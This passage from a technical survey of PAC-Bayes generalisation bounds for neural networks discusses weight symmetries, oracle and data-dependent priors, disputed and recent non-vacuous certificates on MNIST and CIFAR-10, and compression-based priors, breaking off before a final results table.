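Memorisation accounts for only part of that last figure. By the earlier argument for random labels, a classifier that reproduces all but 11.2% of 55,000 random two-way labels requires a divergence of about 18,800 nats from a valid prior. The measured divergence is more than ten times as large. The rest must come from details of the weights that had low probability under P and were not needed to fit the labels, or from a Gaussian Q that fits the region of good weights badly.

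### Many weight vectors for one function

Some of the unpredictable detail has no effect on the classifier. If we swap two units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A layer of 600 units has 600! orderings, roughly 10^1408, and a Gaussian around one trained network covers just one of them.

*Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) proposes a posterior that is an equal mixture of Gaussians, one for each ordering of the units. This mixture makes the same predictions as a single Gaussian, and *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) shows that the two differ only in their divergence from the prior. If the prior P treats all units alike, as a zero-centred Gaussian with equal widths does, the mixture's divergence is smaller by at most ln(600!), about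 3,240 nats, for each layer of 600 units.

A network with two such layers has about 840,000 weights when its inputs are MNIST images, close to the number in the invented example. Accounting for permutations would remove at most 6,500 of the 222,000 nats, so permutations explain little of the distance. They explain even less when the prior is centred on the random initial weights, because those weights already distinguish one unit from another.

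Rescaling can matter more. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, give the smallest example, a network with one hidden unit:

f(x) = w₂ · max(w₁x, 0).

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) define the same function. Under a prior centred on zero with σ = 1, the distance term of the KL divergence is 1 nat for the first pair and 50 nats for the second. Multiplying the first weight and dividing the second by a larger factor can make this term arbitrarily large without changing the function.

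Rouchouse and colleagues therefore searched for the rescalings of P and Q that minimise the divergence. They tested fully connected networks of various widths on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The search typically reduced the divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half, and it made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. In the invented example, a fourfold reduction would leave a divergence of 55,600 nats and a kl limit of 60% at zero training errors. That limit would no longer be vacuous for ten classes, but it would have little practical use.

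This method does not break the rule against adjusting the prior after training, because a rescaled prior is the same distribution over classifiers. In the proof, P matters only through Z(S), which depends on the errors of the classifiers drawn from P. Rescaling does not change those errors, so Z(S) stays the same and the search needs no union bound. Changing the width of P, by contrast, changes which classifiers are likely.

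In principle, one could remove the effect of all rescalings at once by measuring the divergence between the distributions of quantities that rescaling does not change, such as the products of weights along paths through the network together with the signs of the weights. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that this divergence is never larger than the one their search finds. However, this divergence has no closed formula, even when P and Q are Gaussian.

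### What the random seed and the sample contribute

Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. The initial weights and the order of the batches are random. Dziugaite and colleagues note that two independent runs on the same data would usually end at quite different weights.

This randomness need not loosen the bound, because P may depend on the random seed. But the seed does not determine the images and labels in the batches, and a different batch early in training can change the weights at every later step.

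Dziugaite and colleagues compared pairs of training runs that shared a seed and began with the same examples. One run used the whole training set and the other used only its initial part. The final weights agreed much better when this shared part was larger, and the researchers concluded that most of the variability in SGD arises at the beginning of training.

Continuing SGD to a lower training error before computing the bound made the bound looser. The proposed explanation is that the extra optimisation adds variation to the weights that the priors could not predict. Practitioners who train until the network fits every example therefore get a looser bound, at least with priors of this type.

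### The oracle prior

How well could anyone predict the weights without seeing the sample? Suppose that we know the data distribution D and the learning method, and have unlimited computing power. We could run the method on every sample that D might produce and average the resulting posteriors. This average is the oracle prior,

P* = E_S[ Q_S ],

where Q_S is the posterior that the method produces from S. P* is distribution-dependent and therefore a legitimate prior. Dziugaite and colleagues credit John Langford and Avrim Blum with first choosing a prior to minimise the expected bound, in 2003.

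To see why no other prior has a smaller expected divergence, split the logarithm in the KL divergence:

ln( q_S(w) / p(w) ) = ln( q_S(w) / p*(w) ) + ln( p*(w) / p(w) ).

Now average over w drawn from Q_S, and then over samples. The last term does not involve S except through w, and a w generated in these two stages has distribution P*. Therefore

E_S[ KL(Q_S‖P) ] = E_S[ KL(Q_S‖P*) ] + KL(P*‖P).

The second term on the right is the amount added by choosing a prior P other than P*, and it is zero when P = P*. The first term, which is the same whatever prior we choose, is the mutual information I(W; S) between the weights and the sample. It measures how much knowing the sample reduces uncertainty about the weights on average, in nats, and is zero only if the weights do not depend on the sample.

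The oracle prior P* thus minimises the expected value of any linear PAC-Bayes bound with fixed constants. When the divergence is under a square root, P* minimises only an upper limit on the expected bound. For a given sample, another prior may give a tighter bound.

With Gaussians of one fixed width σ, the oracle centres P at the average of the trained weights over all samples. The expected divergence is then the mean squared distance of the trained weights from that average, divided by 2σ². In the invented example, a divergence of 5,000 nats would require a typical distance of 3 instead of 20, so the centre of P would have to match each of the million trained weights to about 0.003, a tenth of σ. If different samples moved the weights in unrelated directions, the average would stay at the initial weights, and the oracle prior would be no better than one centred at the random initialisation.

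One can estimate the average, which is the oracle's centre, with fresh data. Dziugaite and colleagues trained a second network from the same seed on an independent "ghost" sample. Its weights are an unbiased but noisy estimate of the average, so the expected squared distance between two such networks is twice the mean squared distance of either from the average. An analyst with that much fresh data could also use it to train a better classifier or test the existing one. Dziugaite and colleagues recommend the method for studying why a network generalises, not for getting the tightest guarantee.

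### One hundred examples and a vacuous oracle prior

Even the oracle prior can fail on an easy task. Dziugaite and colleagues adapted an example by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter into a two-class problem for a linear classifier with 100 training examples. A few coordinates of each input carry the signal, which is a fixed vector multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. The many remaining coordinates are Gaussian noise.

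The learning method passes through the examples once. At example t, it multiplies the input by its label and by 1/t, then adds the result to the weights. Both signal and noise accumulate, and at the end the method adds further Gaussian noise to the weights. The shrinking step size is meant to imitate a common practice in SGD, in which early examples influence the result more than late ones.

In this problem, the oracle prior gives a vacuous bound, because the expected value of the linear bound exceeds 1 even with the best trade-off constant β. The information term alone is enough to make it exceed 1. Since the oracle prior is optimal for this expectation, every other prior independent of the whole sample also gives a vacuous expected bound. Knowing D perfectly does not help, because the noise in the first few inputs is specific to the sample.

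The remedy is to let the prior depend on those inputs. Dziugaite and colleagues used the average posterior given the first 24 examples as the prior and measured the empirical risk on the other 76. The expected bound fell to about 0.15. So few examples suffice because of the step sizes, which make the variance that the t-th example adds to the weights proportional to 1/t². The first example therefore contributes 61% of the total variance from the sample, and the first 24 together contribute 98%. The prior has to allow for only the remaining 2%, although the penalty in the bound is divided by 76 instead of 100.

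The example was designed to make this point, and it depends on the decreasing steps and a small sample. It still shows that a vacuous bound need not result from a poorly chosen data-independent prior. For a real network, whether trading examples for a better prior is worthwhile depends on how much the early data influence the network's weights.

### How much of the prior must fall on good classifiers

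The same function can have many distant representations in weight space, so distance between weights does not fully measure how far a prior is from a trained network. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel and colleagues (2025) asked what a prior needs if Q can be the best distribution of any shape, not just a Gaussian around one trained network.

Their theorem covers bounds that depend on Q only through its empirical risk and a divergence such as KL, and that do not decrease when either of them increases. The PAC-Bayes-kl, square-root and linear bounds all qualify. For such a bound, the best value over all Q depends only on the distribution of empirical risk under P. One could estimate this distribution by drawing weights from P many times and making a histogram of their training errors. The architecture, the number of weights and the geometry of the weight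 space affect the best value only through this distribution.

The proof takes any Q and averages its density relative to P over weight vectors with the same training error. This leaves the empirical risk R̂(Q) unchanged and, by Jensen's inequality, cannot increase the divergence. It then remains only to choose how strongly to favour each level of error, which is a one-dimensional problem even for a network with a million weights. The Gibbs posterior has this form because it reweights P by training error alone.

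A prior can therefore yield a better certificate for real labels than for random ones only if it gives more probability to classifiers with low training error on the real labels than to classifiers with low training error on the random ones. Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that this conflicts with the view of the prior as a mere technical device. A prior has to favour classifiers that suit the task in order to give a tight bound.

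They worked out the required probability for the linear bound of Catoni. With n = 60,000, a confidence of 96.5% and a target risk of 1.5%, their numerical evaluation shows that P must give classifiers with less than 1% training error a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹. (The condition they prove analytically is somewhat weaker, 5.3 × 10⁻¹² for errors below about 1.7%.)

A simplified prior shows where the number comes from. Let a fraction p of P consist of classifiers with no training errors, and let the rest be poor. The best Q concentrates on the good fraction, at a divergence of ln(1/p). With the most favourable λ, the linear bound then reaches a target G when

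ln(1/p) = 2nG² − ln(1/δ) = 27 − 3.4 ≈ 23.6 nats,

which gives p ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹. The entire divergence may therefore be no more than 23.6 nats, about the information in ten random choices among ten options.

An uninformed prior falls far short of the required chance of one in 19 billion. If each MNIST image receives an independent random label, the chance of an error below 1.65% is less than 10^(−50,000). Picard-Weibel and colleagues also considered much more informed priors. Suppose that every classifier under P separates the ten digits perfectly but assigns the ten names in random order. The chance that all the names are right is 1/10!, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is sufficient. If the classifiers instead separate the images into 20 equal clusters, two for each digit, and label each cluster at random, the chance that all the labels are right is 10⁻²⁰, which is far too small.

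These figures apply to Catoni's bound, and tighter bounds would require less. For the same target and confidence, the kl form permits a divergence of about 897 nats when Q makes no training errors. The prior would then need a probability of only roughly 10⁻³⁹⁰ on perfect classifiers, and a prior that labels clusters at random could handle almost 390 clusters instead of ten. The figure of 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ therefore mostly reflects how Catoni's bound treats small errors. However, the theorem about the distribution of empirical risk applies to both bounds, and 897 nats is still only 1/250 of the divergence in the invented example.

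For real networks, nobody knows the total probability that a standard Gaussian prior P gives to classifiers with low error. A Gaussian Q around one trained network provides only a lower limit. If nearly every draw from Q is accurate and its divergence from P is 222,000 nats, then P gives accurate networks a total probability of at least about e^(−222,000). The total may be much higher, because there may be many accurate networks outside the region Q covers.

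In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured how far the weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model, can move in various directions before its predictions change noticeably. They estimated that a random draw from the initialisation lands in this neighbourhood of the trained weights with probability 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), which corresponds to about 830 million nats. The method tends to underestimate the probability, and Scherlis and Belrose do not know by how much. The estimate also excludes networks that perform equally well in a different way, which count in the theorem of Picard-Weibel and colleagues.

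Some evidence suggests that ordinary priors do favour useful functions. Scherlis and Belrose deliberately trained an image classifier to generalise badly and found that the neighbourhood around it was smaller than the one around its normal counterpart. Głuch and Urbanke define the complexity of a function as minus the logarithm of the prior probability of weights that approximate it. They prove a PAC-Bayes bound on the expected risk in which this complexity replaces the divergence, assuming that the network can represent the true function and that the labels contain Gaussian noise.

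For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single input, the complexity of a piecewise linear function grows with the number of places where its slope changes. In a linear model with fixed basis functions, this complexity is nearly the same for all functions. A network's prior can thus give simple functions much more probability than complicated ones, though this calculation covers only very small networks. However, Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that in very wide, fully connected networks with centred Gaussian weights, the outputs become insensitive to the input as the number of layers grows. Almost every network drawn from such a prior would be useless as a classifier.

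### Thresholds on a line

Livni and Moran (2020) proved in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that, for a very simple class of predictors called threshold classifiers, no learning method can have both low risk and a small divergence on every distribution. A threshold classifier on the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … assigns −1 to every number up to some cut-off and +1 to every larger number. These classifiers are easy to learn, because choosing any cut-off that agrees with a sample of fewer than 50 examples is enough for a risk below 1/4 with 99% confidence, however large the numbers are.

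Their theorem states that for any learning method, sample size m and number N, there is a data distribution that some threshold classifies perfectly, but on which, for any prior, the sample has a probability of at least 1/16 of leading to a divergence above N or a risk above 1/4. This holds even if the prior is chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. A method that reliably learns thresholds must therefore have an arbitrarily large divergence on some distributions, and the PAC-Bayes bound is vacuous there.

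Suppose the inputs are uniform on the whole numbers up to 10^100, the true cut-off is in the middle, and we draw 50 examples. The method that puts the cut-off at the largest example labelled −1 usually gets close enough for a risk of about 2%. But the exact position of the learned cut-off depends on one random input, which could be any of about 10^98 numbers. No prior can give them all a substantial probability, so even with the oracle prior the expected divergence is about 227 nats. With 50 examples, this gives a kl limit of about 99% on the risk.

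Rounding the cut-off to one of 1,000 evenly spaced values would solve the problem for this distribution, since a uniform prior over those values limits the divergence to 6.9 nats. But the rounded method fails when all the inputs lie between two neighbouring values. The theorem shows that every method has a similar weakness. Its proof uses Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics about unavoidable regularity in large structures, to find a set of numbers on which the method's output depends almost solely on the order of the examples. On that set, replacing one example moves the jump in the classifier's predictions, and no prior can give enough probability to every position the jump could take.

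The difficult distribution is chosen after the method and depends on it, and no single distribution is difficult for every method. If we know how the inputs are distributed, we can choose a small set of thresholds in advance so that any true cut-off is close to one of them. About 1/ε thresholds are enough for a risk of order ε, and a uniform prior over them gives a divergence of about ln(1/ε).

Training a neural network is a learning method, so the theorem applies to it when the task is to learn thresholds from arbitrarily large numbers. It does not imply that bounds for networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 must be vacuous, because those distributions were not constructed to make SGD fail. The guaranteed divergence also grows extremely slowly with the range of inputs, because the formula takes the logarithm m times in succession. Even starting from the number of possible MNIST images, around 10^1888,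 the result is negative after five or six logarithms, whereas m is 60,000 for the MNIST training set.

The theorem requires the prior to be independent of the entire sample. If we instead learn the cut-off from half of the examples and centre P on the result, the divergence can be zero, and we can use the other half to measure the risk.

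## How tight are bounds whose prior is centred on the random initialisation?

With priors centred on the random initial weights, researchers have obtained upper bounds on the error rate of 16% to 22% for a two-class version of MNIST and about 30% for the usual ten-class task. For CIFAR-10, the lowest such bound reported in 2025 is about 74%. The classifiers covered by these bounds also make more errors than ordinarily trained networks. One group reported a bound of 2.3% for ten-class MNIST, but another group could not reproduce it.

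### Why the initial weights are a better centre than zero

The prior can be centred on the random initial weights because they do not depend on the data, as Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari point out in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019). One can also fix the seed, which makes the centre a constant, so the bound fails on at most a fraction δ of samples. Since this holds for every seed, it also holds on average over seeds.

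A prior centred on zero is equally legitimate, but its KL term also grows with the size of the random initial weights. Dziugaite and Roy initialised the roughly 471,000 weights of their 600-unit network from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at two standard deviations, so the initial weight vector was about 24 from zero. They started optimising the bound with a prior variance of e⁻⁶, a standard deviation of 0.05. At that width, centring the prior on zero adds about 118,000 nats for the initial values alone, which is enough to make a two-class bound from 55,000 examples vacuous. Shrinking unneeded weights towards zero would remove part of this addition, and centring the prior on the initial values avoids it entirely.

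Dziugaite and Roy found that centring the prior on the initial weights gave much better bounds than centring it on zero, and they attribute this to the random initialisation breaking the symmetry between hidden units. Permutations of 600 units account for at most 3,240 nats, so most of the saving in the calculation above comes from the shorter distance between the prior's centre and the trained weights.

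Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, measured the effect of the centre of P separately. Dziugaite and Roy had moved that centre, optimised the mean and variances of Q, and merged ten digits into two classes, so nobody could tell which change mattered. Pitas trained networks with two hidden layers on 50,000 examples from MNIST or CIFAR-10, using all ten classes or merging them into five or two. Pitas kept the mean of Q at the trained weights and, in the basic comparison, gave P and Q a single shared variance.

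On MNIST, Pitas turned vacuous bounds into non-vacuous ones by moving the centre of the prior from zero to the initial weights. Fitting a separate variance to each weight then barely improved the bounds. This was partly due to the fitting procedure, since calculating the variances from a quadratic approximation to the loss improved the bounds by 5–10%, though they remained far from tight. On CIFAR-10, all the bounds were vacuous with either centre. One explanation Pitas offers is that the CIFAR-10 networks had overfitted much more.

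Pitas's plots omit the allowance of about 0.06 for estimating the empirical risk from only 1,000 sampled networks, so strictly valid bounds would be higher. The omission affects both prior centres in the same way. Dziugaite and Roy also moved the mean of Q and found this necessary for their tightest bounds, so the results do not show that their optimisation was useless.

### Optimising a Gaussian around a trained network

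In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks with only two hidden units. They tested how far each trained weight could move on its own before the training error rose noticeably, and set the noise on that weight accordingly. In a large network, most single weights have almost no effect on the training error, so this test does not measure how much noise all the weights can tolerate together.

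In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent to set all the noise levels jointly. They first trained each network by SGD for 20 passes through the 55,000 images. The trained weights became the starting mean of Q, and each weight received its own variance. P was centred on the initial weights, with one variance λ for all of them. Over another 200,000 steps, they adjusted the mean and variances of Q, together with λ, to reduce

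average loss under Q + √( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(π²j²/6) + ln(n/δ) ] / (2(n − 1)) ).

The loss here is the logistic loss, a smooth upper bound on the error rate, because the error rate changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. At each step, the optimiser drew fresh noise for the weights and used the resulting network to estimate the gradient.

The term with j comes from a union bound over the permitted values of λ, which is needed because λ is chosen after seeing the data. These values are λ = 0.1 · e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, so neighbouring values differ by about 1%. The jth value is assigned a fraction 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability, and these fractions sum to 1 over the infinite grid. At λ = e⁻⁶, j is about 370 and the term adds 12.3 nats, which is negligible compared with a divergence of several thousand. Dziugaite and Roy treated λ as continuous during the optimisation and rounded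 it to the grid before computing the certificate.

For the certificate itself they returned to the error rate and the kl form of the bound. They estimated the empirical risk from 150,000 networks drawn from Q, and allowed a failure probability of 2.5% for the bound and 1% for the sampling. The results for the two-class task were:

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL in nats | Test error after SGD | Training error of Q | Test error of Q | Certificate |
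|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 1200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 1200, 1200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | vacuous |

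The certificates are about five to six times the test error of Q. They grow slowly with network size. The largest network has seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its certificate is only 5 percentage points higher. These were the first non-vacuous bounds that Dziugaite and Roy knew of for trained networks with more weights than training examples.

With random labels the square-root penalty alone was 1.352, so the bound correctly gives no assurance about a network that has memorised its labels. Setting Q equal to P would have given zero divergence, an empirical risk near 50% and a certificate of about 52%, but the optimisation started from the memorising network and never came near that solution. The certificates for real labels may also be higher than the best a Gaussian Q could achieve with the same prior.

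### Training directly on the bound

Rivasplata and colleagues dropped the separate SGD stage. In their method, Q starts out equal to P, with a divergence of zero, and gradient descent minimises a PAC-Bayes bound from the first step. One of their two objectives is the quadratic bound

R(Q) ≤ ( √( R̂(Q) + K/2 ) + √( K/2 ) )²,

where K is the right-hand side of the kl bound. It follows from the refined version of Pinsker's inequality, so it penalises the divergence more realistically when errors are rare. The other objective is a linear bound that holds for all values of its trade-off constant at once, so training can adjust the constant along with Q.

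Their smooth loss was the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. They kept it bounded by preventing that probability from falling below a small fixed value. They also tried a dozen widths for the prior and kept the run with the lowest bound. The correct penalty for that choice is only 2.5 nats.

In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) developed the approach further and called its aim self-certified learning. A self-certified method trains a predictor on all the available data and also produces a reasonably tight certificate for it, without a held-out test set. Whether data-free priors can achieve this depends heavily on one disputed result.

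### The disputed 2.3% certificate on MNIST

Rivasplata and colleagues reported a certificate of 2.3% on ten-class MNIST, for a classifier with a test error of 1.4%. On the two-class task they reported 2.2%, where Dziugaite and Roy had obtained 20.1%. They said that the certificate was three times the test error in initial CIFAR-10 experiments, but did not publish the figures. They concluded that self-certification needed more work.

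Dziugaite and colleagues tried to reproduce the MNIST result with two hidden layers of 600 units and a Gaussian prior centred on the initial weights. Over ten random seeds, their mean certificate was 30.3% and their mean test error was 11.6%. They could not explain the difference from the original result, even after corresponding with the original researchers. Both figures were worse than the original ones, so a trade-off between accuracy and tightness cannot explain the difference.

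The 2.3% figure implies a remarkably small divergence. With Rivasplata and colleagues' 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a kl limit of 2.3% allows a divergence of at most about 1,150 nats, even if Q makes no training errors. If Q's training error equals its test error of 1.4%, the maximum is about 100 nats. Dziugaite and Roy's optimisation ended with a divergence of more than 5,000 nats, on an easier task and with a less accurate classifier.

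The two experiments may have differed in set-up. The 2019 paper describes three hidden layers of 600 units, and its lowest bound in a comparison of noise distributions came from Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. Neither difference seems likely to explain a thirteenfold gap. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2019 paper, later attributed their tight certificates to priors trained on a subset of the data. The discrepancy is unresolved, but a figure near 30% has better support, because García-Pérez and colleagues obtained almost the same value with a similar network in October 2025.

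### Certificates from 2025

García-Pérez and colleagues derived two new closed forms of the kl bound. The table applies them to the earlier worked example, in which Q errs on 2% of 60,000 training examples and has a divergence of 5,000 nats. R̂ stands for R̂(Q).

| Form | Upper limit on R(Q) | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root | R̂ + √(K/2) | 22.4% |
| Quadratic | ( √(R̂ + K/2) + √(K/2) )² | 20.5% |
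| New, refining the quadratic form | ( √(R̂ + K(1 − R̂)/2) + √(K(1 − R̂)/2) )² | 20.2% |
| New, additive | R̂ + K + √(2R̂K) | 16.1% |
| Exact kl limit | found numerically | 13.4% |

The new forms are always at least as tight as the quadratic one, though the square-root form can be tighter when both R̂ and K are larger. The new forms are useful in training, which needs a gradient, while the final certificate can use the exact kl limit.

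García-Pérez and colleagues also showed how to train on the exact limit. Write p for the empirical risk and q for the certificate, so that kl(p‖q) = K. Differentiating both sides shows that the change in q is proportional to

[ ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) + ln(q/p) ] × (change in p) + (change in K).

The bracket is the amount by which K must fall to offset each unit of added training error. In the worked example it is about 2.03, so one more percentage point of training error is worthwhile only if it lowers K by at least 0.0203, which is about 1,200 nats of divergence. An objective based on a looser formula gets this rate wrong and leads training to a worse compromise between error and divergence.

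Cross-entropy distorts the rate as well. On MNIST the bounded cross-entropy was roughly a quarter to a third of the error rate, so training on it undervalued errors relative to divergence. The two quantities were almost proportional during training, and García-Pérez and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the cross-entropy by their estimated ratio. In a further experiment they tuned the weight on the divergence, which needs no correction because it affects only Q. The resulting certificates for ten-class MNIST were:

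| Training objective | Cross-entropy | Rescaled to the error rate | Rescaled, with tuned weight on KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 42.5% | 34.5% | 31.5% |
| New additive form | 33.5% | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Exact kl limit | 35.6% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

The better formulas helped considerably at first, but with a tuned weight all three objectives reached the same certificate. The remaining looseness therefore has little to do with the choice of formula and must come from the distance to the prior, the restriction to Gaussians with independent noise, or the search failing to find the best such Gaussian. Changing the random initialisation also made little difference. With the exact objective and rescaling, certificates for ten seeds mostly fell within 0.6 percentage points of their mean.

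On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues used small convolutional networks. With the rescaled exact objective they obtained:

| Layers | Weights | Training error of Q | KL per training example | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9,946 | 58.7% | 0.051 nats | 73.8% |
| 4 | 315,722 | 57.6% | 0.077 nats | 75.8% |
| 5 | 12,266 | 60.1% | 0.056 nats | 75.6% |

These certificates are non-vacuous for ten classes but very loose. Training was also fragile. On the five-layer network, the other two objectives ended with a divergence of zero and a certificate above 90%, which means Q had stayed at the untrained prior. Larger networks gave vacuous bounds in the same way.

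García-Pérez and colleagues call these the first non-vacuous CIFAR-10 bounds for neural networks, but that claim is too broad. Dziugaite and colleagues had already reported a bound of about 23% for a 20-layer network, using a prior trained on part of the data, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had also announced non-vacuous CIFAR-10 bounds. García-Pérez and colleagues deliberately exclude priors trained on part of the data because, on CIFAR-10, they consider the method equivalent to splitting the data into a training set and a test set. Their claim could hold only for data-free Gaussian priors of the kind discussed here. Even then, the unpublished experiments of Rivasplata and colleagues would have given non-vacuous bounds if the test error was below 30%.

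### The accuracy lost and the network that the bound describes

The divergence penalty keeps Q from fitting the training data closely. In Dziugaite and Roy's two-class experiments, test error for the 600-unit network rose modestly, from 1.8% after SGD to 3.4% under Q. The increase was much larger in the ten-class experiments that trained on the bound from the start. The classifier that García-Pérez and colleagues trained with the additive form misclassified 16.3% of MNIST test images, while Rivasplata and colleagues found an error rate of about 1.4% with ordinary SGD. On CIFAR-10, the certified classifiers misclassified more than half of their training images, whereas the 20-layer network of Dziugaite and colleagues has a test error of about 16% after ordinary training.

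Adding noise to the weights accounts for part of the loss in accuracy. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues distinguish three ways of predicting with a trained Q: draw new weights for each input, always use the mean weights, or average the predictions of many draws. For the MNIST classifier with 16.3% test error, the mean network misclassified 9.6% of test images and the averaged predictions were wrong on 9.3%. The certificate of 33.5% applies only to drawing new weights for each input. Even the mean network's error rate is several times that of an ordinarily trained network.

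Dziugaite and Roy's method starts from an ordinary trained network. To check whether the certificate at least describes a close neighbour of that network, they drew 10,000 weight vectors from the optimised Q and measured their distances from the mean of Q, relative to the noise in Q. For the networks trained on real labels, no draw was closer to the mean than the original SGD weights were. They concluded that the SGD solution lies well inside the region that Q covers.

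This test is easy to pass when a network has hundreds of thousands of weights. A divergence of 5,144 nats limits the squared distance between the mean of Q and the initial weights to 10,288 λ. It also means that the noise on most weights must be nearly as wide as the prior, so a typical draw from Q lies at a squared distance of about 471,000 λ from the mean. The untrained initial network would therefore probably pass the test too, although it classifies no better than chance.

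## Can a prior that favours compressible networks do better?

A prior that favours networks with short descriptions gives tighter upper bounds on the error rate than a Gaussian prior centred on the initial weights. In 2022 such a prior gave bounds of 11.6% for ten-class MNIST and 58.2% for CIFAR-10, whereas the 2025 bounds with a Gaussian prior were about 30% and 74%. With the short-description prior, the bound also applies to a single network instead of a stochastic classifier, but that network is compressed and usually makes more errors than an ordinarily trained one.

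### From a file size to a bound

Suppose a fixed program, the decoder, turns strings of bits into networks, and no valid string is the beginning of another. Such a code is called prefix-free, and the decoder can stop as soon as it has read a valid string. If we feed it fair coin tosses, it reads a given valid string of b bits with probability 2^(−b). It reads at most one valid string before stopping, so the probabilities of all valid strings sum to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality, and it lets us define a prior that gives a network with a b-bit description a probability of at least 2^(−b).

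Let Q put all its probability on that one network, w. As on any countable list, KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(w)), which is now at most b ln 2. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound becomes

kl( R̂(w) ‖ R(w) ) ≤ [ b ln 2 + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n,

so each bit of the description adds 0.69 nats. (For single networks, a weighted union bound over Chernoff's inequality gives the same result with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ), which saves about 6 nats on MNIST.) The divergence is finite although Q contains only one network, so the bound holds for an ordinary deterministic classifier.

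An ordinary file is not prefix-free, because nothing in it marks the end. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple conversion to prefix-free form that lengthens a file of b bits to b + 2 log₂ b + 1 bits.

If a network fits in a 1,000-byte file and misclassifies 2% of the 60,000 MNIST training images, its file has 8,000 bits, and the conversion adds 27. Multiplying the total by ln 2 gives 5,564 nats, and ln(2√n/δ) adds 9.2 at δ = 0.05. Dividing the sum by 60,000 gives 0.0929, and inverting kl at an empirical risk of 2% gives an upper limit of 14.4% on the error rate.

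Even with no training errors, the bound on the error rate is better than random guessing only if the KL divergence is less than about 138,000 nats. This is 199,000 bits, or 24 KB (at 8,192 bits per KB), so the network's compressed file must be smaller than a plain list of the 60,000 labels. A network with one hidden layer of 600 units has about 477,000 weights for this task, which take up 1,860 KB at the usual 32 bits each. Even at one bit per weight, they would take up 58 KB.

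### Why the code comes before the data

The decoder defines the prior, so the analyst must fix the decoder before seeing the sample. Choosing a string means choosing the posterior Q, which may depend on the sample. The analyst can therefore train on the sample, compress the result and try many compression settings, provided the same decoder can read every string that could result.

The decoder must be chosen independently of the training data. Otherwise, the analyst could store the trained weights in the decoder and have it output them when given the one-bit string "0". The prior would then depend on the data, just as a Gaussian prior does when it is centred on the trained weights.

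The file must include everything the decoder needs that was chosen using the sample, such as a table of rounded values or the positions of pruned weights. Selecting one of K settings listed in advance takes log₂ K bits. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, searched a grid of at most 720 combinations, which adds 9.5 bits. Their grid does not include the architecture, although they preferred a small convolutional network because it gave better bounds than a larger one. Including that choice would add only a few bits.

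### Compressed image classifiers

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues introduced this approach for large networks in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2019). They removed most of a network's weights and rounded the rest to a short list of values. They described the compressed network by the positions of the remaining weights, the list of values, and a fixed-length entry for each remaining weight. Their prior was a mixture of Gaussians centred on the networks that such a code can describe, so Q could include noise around the compressed network.

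According to Lotfi and colleagues, this gave a 6.23 KB network and an upper limit of 46% on its error rate on MNIST. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the compressed network was 358 KB and the limit was 96.5%, compared with an error rate of 99.9% for random guessing.

Lotfi and colleagues improved on these results by restricting training itself. They wrote the network's D weights as

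w = w₀ + Av,

where w₀ is the random initialisation, A is a fixed random matrix, and v is a vector of d numbers, with d much smaller than D. Only v changes in training. The decoder regenerates w₀ and A from a random seed, so the file needs to contain only v. A harder task needs a larger d, and the search over d finds the best compromise between file size and training error.

They then rounded each entry of v to one of L values, and continued training so that the entries and the permitted values adapted to each other. An arithmetic code gives frequent values shorter descriptions. If H is the entropy of the value frequencies in bits, the file has at most about

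dH + L(16 + log₂ d) + 2

bits, where the middle term covers the permitted values and their frequencies. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, the best setting was d = 1,000 and L = 7. The 1,000 entries take at most 2,807 bits, and the rest adds fewer than 200.

In theory, the prior is a universal prior, which gives a network the probability 2^(−K), up to a constant factor, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the network. Nobody can compute K in general, but the size of any compressed file of the network gives an upper limit on it. Using that limit in place of K may loosen the bound but keeps it valid.

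With data-independent priors and 95% confidence, the results were:

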